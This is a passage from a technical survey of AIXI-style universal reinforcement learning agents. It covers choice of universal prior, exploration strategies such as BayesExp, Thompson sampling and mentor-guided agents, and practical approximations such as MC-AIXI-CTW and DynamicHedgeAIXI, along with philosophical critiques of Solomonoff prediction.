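
The right side is an average over machines with most of its weight on the machine for ξ'.

An average of universal priors over all machines is itself a universal prior. This also holds for environments, so an agent with such a prior is still AIXI. But averaging doesn't rule out any bad universal prior, because each one is also an average under some hyperprior H. The designer now has to choose H instead of the machine U.

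Averaging can still help if the machines make different mistakes. Suppose machine A gives a drop behind the doorway a probability of 0.99 and machine B gives it 0.01, and both have predicted everything else equally well. With equal weights, the probability of a drop is 0.5, so entering is worth 0.5 per step. That is more than the 0.3 for staying outside, so the robot enters. It stays outside only if A has more than about 70% of the weight. But ten machines built around the same simulator will probably all mistake a black carpet for a hole.

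Young uses a hyperprior mainly to learn from a collection of separate recordings. Joining them into one long sequence would add information they did not contain, such as their order. With a hyperprior, each machine instead predicts every recording from the beginning, and the machine's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to that recording.

For example, suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the probability that the first ball in any film will come out from behind the screen is 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. If the films show nothing else, then after three films in which the ball comes out, A has 64 times the weight of B, and the predicted probability that it will come out in a fourth has risen from 0.5 to 0.79. Young also shows that the earlier bound on a mixture's regret holds for the whole collection, with machines in place of hypotheses, regardless of the number of films.

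The films can also make the mistake about the doorway worse. If A predicts rolling balls better than B, A's weight rises, and its prediction about dark doorways counts for more.

### Adding exploration

*From AGI to ASI* notes that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how it stops. One lever always gives a reward of 1/2. A second lever gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the prior probability that it never switches to 1 is 1/2. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

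At the start, trying the second lever once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the lever will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore never tries it again, even if the lever starts giving rewards at step 200.

Lattimore's 2013 thesis introduced an agent called BayesExp that keeps exploring. It calculates how much information it expects to gain over its effective horizon by following the most informative policy. If this exceeds a threshold, it follows that policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. The threshold falls over time, but exploration still becomes rarer because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn.

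BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for every reference machine, so its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero. The guarantee requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age.

Another way to explore is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment in the mixture. This property, called asymptotic optimality in mean, allows the agent to make bad mistakes forever, as long as their probability shrinks to zero.

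Both agents eventually go through the doorway. BayesExp expects to gain about 0.08 bits from entering, since it is already fairly sure of the answer, and it enters once its threshold is low enough. The Thompson sampler draws the hypothesis "room" with probability 0.01 each time:

| Number of draws | Probability that the robot has entered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

If there is a room, the robot gains 0.7 at every later step. If there is a drop, the same exploration destroys it.

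Even without traps, exploration can lose more reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues describe a choice between an option known to be good and many others, one of which is slightly better, though the agent doesn't know which. Suppose a familiar button gives a reward of 0.99, and one of 100 other buttons gives 1 while the rest give nothing. The Thompson sampler presses about 50 buttons before it finds the best one. It then gains an extra 0.01 per step, so it needs roughly 5,000 steps to make up the loss. With a lifetime of 100 steps, AIXI would press the familiar button every time and receive 1 less in total than an agent that knew the best button from the start.

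The guarantee for Thompson sampling also doesn't limit how long the agent can take to perform well. The universal mixture ξ is one of the hypotheses in its own class, and a designer can give it a prior probability close to 1. The sampler then draws ξ nearly every time and acts as AIXI would with ξ as its prior, even if ξ is dogmatic.

A simpler method is to act at random now and then. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that an agent which does this at a fixed rate can come within any chosen distance of the best value and stay there, provided its hypotheses include the correct one about its own future rewards. The agent predicts these rewards directly, without a model of the environment. If the robot had two possible actions and chose at random in one step out of a hundred, these random choices would give it a 0.5% chance of entering the doorway at each step, and a 99%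 chance of entering it within 1,000 steps.

None of these agents is AIXI, because they sometimes take an action that does not have the highest expected reward.

### Why thorough exploration is fatal

Cohen and colleagues show that the danger comes from the guarantee of strong asymptotic optimality. They assume that in the true environment, no sequence of actions brings the agent's value close to the maximum. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent repeatedly tries every computable policy, for any number of steps, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

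Suppose the agent has jumped off a ledge three times and then stops for good. Some computable environment matches everything so far but gives the maximum reward forever after a fourth jump. The agent would miss that reward, so it wouldn't be optimal there. To be optimal in every computable environment, it has to jump again, and the same argument then applies to a fifth jump.

It follows that any event the agent could cause, including its own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes something the agent can no longer cause. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer destroy itself has usually lost most of its other abilities. They prove a slightly weaker result for weak asymptotic optimality.

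One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried, so he never found out. The authors consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring in such cases.

The alternative is to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and some conditions on the discount function, the Thompson sampler's average reward per step approaches that of the best policy. A designer could make the assumption true by putting the robot in a padded room, but then the robot would learn nothing about real drops.

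### Teaching before the agent takes over

An operator can choose the agent's actions for the first n steps, instead of letting it explore, while the agent updates its beliefs. The agent chooses all later actions itself. Unlike a recording made in advance, the operator's choices can target the beliefs that this particular agent would never test.

Suppose the operator has looked behind the doorway and knows that there is a room with a black carpet. She steers the robot in and back out again. In the table, the third hypothesis is that the doorway is safe during the lesson and fatal afterwards:

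| Hypothesis | Before the lesson | After the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.99 | 0 |
| Room | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| Safe only during the lesson | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Entering is now worth 0.99 per step, so the robot goes in by itself.

An operator can also break a dogmatic prior by teaching the robot. If the operator takes one action that the favoured policy would not take and the robot still gets a reward, this rules out the environment in which deviating from the policy brings eternal punishment, and that environment's weight falls to zero.

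The third hypothesis is harder to remove, because nothing in the lesson counts against it. The robot would still stay outside if this hypothesis started with more than 7/3 times the weight of "room". This is unlikely under the usual weights, since its program has to specify when the lesson ends. But for a lesson of any length, one can construct a universal prior that survives it by having the threatened punishment begin one step after the lesson ends.

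If the prior is fixed first, a long enough lesson does work against such delayed dangers. The weights add up to at most 1, so the total weight of the hypotheses in which the doorway becomes fatal after step n shrinks toward zero as n grows, while the weight of "room" stays the same. If the operator keeps using the doorway, the remaining delayed dangers eventually have too little weight to matter. With the usual weights, however, no program can compute how long this takes.

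The operator can also make the robot overconfident. If she inspects dark doorways in advance and takes the robot only through the safe ones, it may later walk into the first drop it meets on its own. She can prevent this by letting the robot's camera record each inspection, including those that reveal a drop.

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly safe to explore: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By the time children are on their own, they should know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

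An agent that is taught is still AIXI, as is one that starts with a record. Teaching takes the operator's time and part of the agent's lifetime, and the operator has to guess which beliefs need a lesson. Thirty separate yes-or-no beliefs may take only thirty tests, but if the danger depends on how they combine, there are about a billion combinations.

### Asking for help later

Letting the agent call on a mentor at any time reduces this guesswork. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting the mentor choose its actions. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does.

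The agent Mentee can hand control to a mentor. If its effective horizon stays bounded and its hypotheses include the mentor's policy and the true environment, the probability that it hands over control goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. At the doorway, Mentee could hand control to a mentor who knows about the room and learn from the visit.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave the agent a penalty of 30 at every step after it fell in. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee collected more reward than the mentor, BayesExp and the Thompson sampler, and handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The test favoured Mentee, because a real mentor would rarely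 know where every trap is.

Mentee can still have a fatal accident when it acts on its own beliefs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reduce this risk with an agent that maximises its expected reward in the worst of a set of plausible world models. A larger set makes the agent more cautious. They prove, under an assumption about the agent's models, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a high probability of never causing an unprecedented event. The agent also asks a mentor for help and eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

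*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that no algorithm is guaranteed to avoid traps in an arbitrary environment. When the agent can ask an advisor, the paper's algorithm limits the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy, but only for a finite set of Markov decision processes with finitely many states, a far smaller class of environments than AIXI's.

An agent that hands over control or plans for the worst case is no longer AIXI. Its guarantee also depends on the mentor. If the mentor never goes through the doorway either, the robot can stay outside forever, earning 0.3 per step, and still satisfy the guarantee.

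## Computable agents with built-in knowledge

No running program can be exact AIXI, with or without a physics prior, because a universal mixture is uncomputable. For a working robot, the useful questions are which hypotheses its program contains, what weights they start with, and whether the program can recover if the built-in knowledge is wrong.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical agent derived from AIXI. The agent replaces both parts of AIXI that no computer can run. It plans by sampling possible futures from its model, with most samples going to promising actions, and predicts by mixing over prediction suffix trees instead of all environments.

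A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from the bits just before it. Each leaf stands for one pattern of recent bits and counts the zeros and ones that have followed that pattern. If b of those n bits were ones, the leaf gives a probability of (b + 1/2)/(n + 1) that the next bit is a one. After ten ones and no zeros, that probability is about 95%.

The designer sets a maximum depth D, which is the number of past bits that a tree may look at. The prior works like a series of coin flips. At each node above the maximum depth, the tree stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise splits on one more past bit. Every such decision halves the tree's weight. For the camera that records one bit per frame, the smallest trees that can learn three of the earlier patterns get these weights:

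| Frames | Past bits needed | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111… (ball stays in view) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1010… (ball blinks) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 11001100… (ball passes behind a screen) | 2 | none | 1/8 | 1/128 |

There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, but the agent doesn't have to update them one by one. The context tree weighting algorithm (the CTW in the name) stores the whole mixture in a single tree, using the rule

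P(node) = 1/2 · P(counts at this node) + 1/2 · P(left child) · P(right child).

A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, which for D = 5 means six of them.

A designer can build in domain knowledge through the choice of the tree's depth and the coding of the percepts. Suppose the robot's history contains one bit each for the action, the observation and the reward at every step. To predict where a ball is ten steps after it rolled behind the screen, a tree has to look back about 30 bits. It also has to learn the eleven-step case separately, because the bit pattern is different. A designer can avoid this by adding a tracker that sets an extra observation bit to 1 while a ball is behind the screen. A very shallow tree can then make the prediction, because the assumption that balls persist is built into the tracker.

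If the balls are really soap bubbles, the agent can still learn that this bit doesn't predict where they are, because the leaves get their probabilities from data. But it can't recover anything the coding left out. The Pac-Man player of Veness and colleagues received 16 bits per observation, so it didn't have to learn to read an image, but it had no access to details outside those 16 bits.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same approach, states that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". This is true of environments in which the rules never change and the next percept depends on a fixed number of recent steps. The agent's average squared prediction error goes to zero in all such environments if its tree is deep enough. But AIXI's mixture also includes Putnam's sequence with red at the prime-numbered positions, which no tree of limited depth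 can learn because the gaps between primes eventually exceed any depth.

### An informed agent that did worse

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports an experiment in which an agent with more knowledge of its world collected less reward. The agents moved through a maze of ten by ten tiles. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent there. Walking over an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. The agents could sense walls next to them, but not the dispenser.

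| | Informed agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knows in advance | The maze and the payout probability | That each tile is of one of a few types |
| Has to learn | Which of 100 tiles has the dispenser | The walls, and the number, places and payouts of dispensers |

Averaged over 50 runs, the general agent earned significantly more reward and explored more of the maze, although both agents effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. Aslanides and colleagues explain that the general agent had more to learn and therefore more reason to explore. Once the informed agent found the dispenser, it stayed there permanently. The general agent sometimes left a working dispenser to look for a better one, which made its rewards more variable.

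This doesn't show that true knowledge is harmful in itself, because a perfect planner could ignore it and lose no expected reward. But these agents planned only six steps ahead. Once the informed agent had searched the nearby tiles, the dispenser was probably beyond its planning range, and it could hardly distinguish between plans. The general agent still assigned some probability to finding reward on a nearby tile, so it had a reason to keep moving.

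The general agent also had built-in knowledge, because its model treats each tile as independent of the others. Without this assumption, it would have to list whole mazes, and even a six-by-six maze with only two tile types has 2^36 versions, about 69 billion. The assumption lets the agent update one tile at a time, which takes less computation than updating the informed agent's 100 hypotheses.

A third agent acted on the best-supported hypothesis in a numbered list, with a preference for low numbers. The numbers stood in for program length, since the programs for different dispenser locations were all equally long. The numbering happened to run row by row from the agent's starting corner, so the agent checked nearby tiles first. In simple mazes where the dispenser always gave a reward, it did much better than an agent that gave every tile the same prior probability, because its apparent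 preference for simplicity was a useful guess about the dispenser's location.

### Adding models while the agent runs

If an agent has no hypothesis about hidden balls, more data will not supply one. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent that a human operator can add models to while it is running. The models are trees again, but a node can now test any yes-or-no property of the history, such as whether a ball went behind the screen without coming out. An agent from 2022 already used such tests, but its designers had to fix them at the start.

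A new model has no record of predictions from which to set its weight, so the new agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, treats the model as if it had predicted exactly as well as the agent itself so far. For example, suppose the agent has two models that started with equal weights and have total losses of 99 and 110 bits. The agent's own loss is then almost exactly 100 bits. If a new model replaces the worse one, it enters with a weight of 2^(−100) against 2^(−99) for the remaining model, which gives it a third of the total. If it inherited the weight of the model it replaces, it would get only 1/2049 of the total and would need to gain 11 bits on the remaining model to reach equal weight.

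The losses measure only how well each model predicts rewards. This avoids a difficulty with the simulator ρ, which had to predict the grain of the wood as well as the path of the ball. But if the robot is rarely rewarded, it may take a long time to tell a good model of the ball from a bad one.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on three problems:

- Rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock again after winning with rock, and otherwise plays at random.
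- A taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drop them off on a grid of two by five squares.
- An epidemic among 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts between them, which the agent can fight by vaccinating or quarantining the best-connected people.

No human took part. Every 4,000 steps, a program replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one trained on the previous 4,000 steps. At first, 5% of a new model's questions came from a list of useful ones, and this share rose by five percentage points with each replacement.

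In the taxi and epidemic problems, the agent did far better than two older methods that build decision trees from the same questions. Its results stayed flat at first, because it had no useful models, and improved once it had some. A version in which new models inherited old weights improved more slowly, especially in the taxi problem. In rock-paper-scissors, where two questions are enough, one of the older methods found them quickly and was more stable than DynamicHedgeAIXI, which also reached optimal play in the end. All these results come from five random seeds.

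A theorem limits how far the agent's estimates of future reward can stray from those of the best sequence of models it was given. The limit grows with the number of times the best model changes, but only logarithmically with the number of models. It doesn't compare the estimates with the real world, so they can still be wrong if every model leaves out something important. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts "a huge burden of learning" on the human expert. In the experiments, somebody had already written the list of useful questions.

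### Networks trained to predict like Solomonoff

A newer approach encodes the prior in the training data. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on sequences from randomly generated programs of limited length and running time. When each training sequence comes from an environment drawn according to its weight, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture with those weights. A perfectly trained network would therefore predict like the mixture, and raising the limits would bring the mixture closer to Solomonoff's.

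Real networks are not perfectly trained. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove how much this matters. Let η be the number of bits by which the network's average loss over a whole sequence exceeds that of the ideal mixture. In an environment of weight w, the network's total squared error is at most

(ln 2) · (√(log₂(1/w)) + √(η/w))².

This counts the error for both possible next bits, so it is twice the earlier measure. For w = 2^(−20), the limit for the ideal mixture is about 14. With an average excess loss of only η = 0.01 bits, the limit for the network is about 7,900.

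The number of errors can really be this large. Suppose a film opening has probability 2^(−20) in the training data. A network could predict the next 10,485 bits after this opening by coin flip, and its average loss would rise by no more than 0.01 bits, because the opening is so rare. In a world where the film always starts this way, the network makes all 10,485 bad predictions. Li and Teng prove that for the universal mixture, infinitely many environments allow errors of this order.

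The network's extra squared error is much smaller when averaged over the training distribution, at most 0.69η, or about 0.007 in this example. A network can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and still fail completely on one rare task.

For the robot, this makes the proportion of physics in the training data important. A designer can take a share λ of the training sequences from simulated balls and screens and the rest from the original source. The resulting mixture, (1 − λ)ξ + λρ, has the same form as reweighting. If the network again comes within 0.01 bits of the ideal, and simulated balls originally made up 2^(−20) of the data, the limits on its extra error are:

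| Share of simulated balls | Extra error on balls | Extra error on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−20) | 7,900 | 0.007 |
| 1/16 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

One sixteenth of the training data is enough to remove almost all the risk on balls, and the limit for everything else remains small. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning a trained network on balls while replaying some of its old data.

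Imperfect training also makes the choice of reference machine matter more. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, an exact universal predictor loses little more than c bits by using the wrong one. When a network is trained on programs for one machine and tested on programs for the other, Li and Teng's limit includes the term 4^c · η. With η = 0.01, this term is about 10,000 for c = 10. For the 600 bits of the physics library, the term has 360 digits, so the limit is too large to guarantee anything.

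Li and Teng report no experiments, and their theorems don't imply that a real network will fail in this way. The limits are also hard to apply to a universal mixture, because nobody can compute the ideal loss, which is needed to measure η. With a finite training set, a network may give probability zero to something it never saw, which can make its expected excess log loss infinite. Its expected squared error stays bounded, however, and the part due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences.

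### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior appeal to convergence to answer objections to the choice of machine, and to approximations to answer the objection that the prior is uncomputable. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two defenses are incompatible.

A usable approximation has to be computable. By Putnam's argument, it gives probability zero to some computable sequence, but a second approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The convergence theorem then doesn't apply, because it requires the two to agree on what has probability zero. According to a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, the second approximation must also give a positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

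For example, suppose predictor A treats the appearance of a ball in each frame as a fair coin flip. Predictor B gives half of its weight to the same hypothesis and half to "no ball ever appears". After ten empty frames, B assigns 99.9% probability to no ball ever appearing, while A still assigns probability 1/2 to a ball in the next frame and will continue to do so however many empty frames follow.

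One could accept only approximations that give probability zero to the same sequences. Neth points out that these approximations would then share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, which Solomonoff wanted to avoid. An anonymous referee suggested instead that the uncomputable prior represents what a person really believes and the approximation is only a calculating aid. Neth doubts that this is possible, because a physical agent can apparently only represent and act on computable probabilities.

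The dilemma refutes the claim that the choice of machine stops mattering for working programs, but such programs can still agree. Two Bayesian predictors converge if both give positive weight to the environment that produces the data, whatever else they leave out. Designers can therefore make programs agree about balls and screens by including the right models of them. With context trees, the depth D determines whether the right model is included. On the frames 11001100…, an agent with D = 2 becomes nearly certain of each next frame, while an agent with D = 1 keeps giving 0 and 1 equal probability, however many frames it sees.

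### Is every program an approximation?

Sterkenburg's more basic objection is that any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff's for some reference machine. For example, one can build a universal machine that runs a program that always expects the ball to blink when the first input bit is 0. When the first bit is 1, the machine waits a billion steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. Approximating this machine's prior with a limit of a million steps yields only the blinking-ball program. With a high enough limit, the other programs appear, so the procedure does converge to a Solomonoff prior.

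If a robot's program is described only as "an approximation of AIXI", one can therefore infer almost nothing about its predictions without also knowing the machine and the limits. One can't even infer that it prefers hypotheses that are simple in any ordinary sense, because every predictor favours sequences that are short in some code, such as the numbered list in the 2017 maze.

The usual reply is that the ideal is still a useful guide for design. Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" for induction systems. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines the best behaviour when computing time doesn't matter and helps people find practical algorithms. Yang-Zhao and colleagues present their agent as further evidence that the theory is a good guide.

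Sterkenburg doubts that the theory offers designers much guidance. It justifies all universal predictors equally, so it gives no reason to approximate one rather than another. It also doesn't show which approximation will predict better in the near future, and no computable approximation keeps the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. In his view, the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it is more useful to accept that every learning program has a bias and to think hard about what that bias should be.

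The history of these agents supports part of the reply. Veness and colleagues took the overall design from AIXI: a mixture of models, a penalty for complicated ones, and planning that counts the value of information. Comparison with AIXI also helped Yang-Zhao and colleagues identify a fault in earlier agents. AIXI's mixture has no missing hypotheses, so they looked at what a fixed list of models leaves out.

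But most of that design is common to AIξ with any mixture, and the experiments don't test whether approximating a universal mixture helps. DynamicHedgeAIXI improved when someone gave it better questions, and the agents in the maze differed because of their model classes. The designers had a theoretical reason to want more hypotheses, but they had to decide for themselves which ones to add first.
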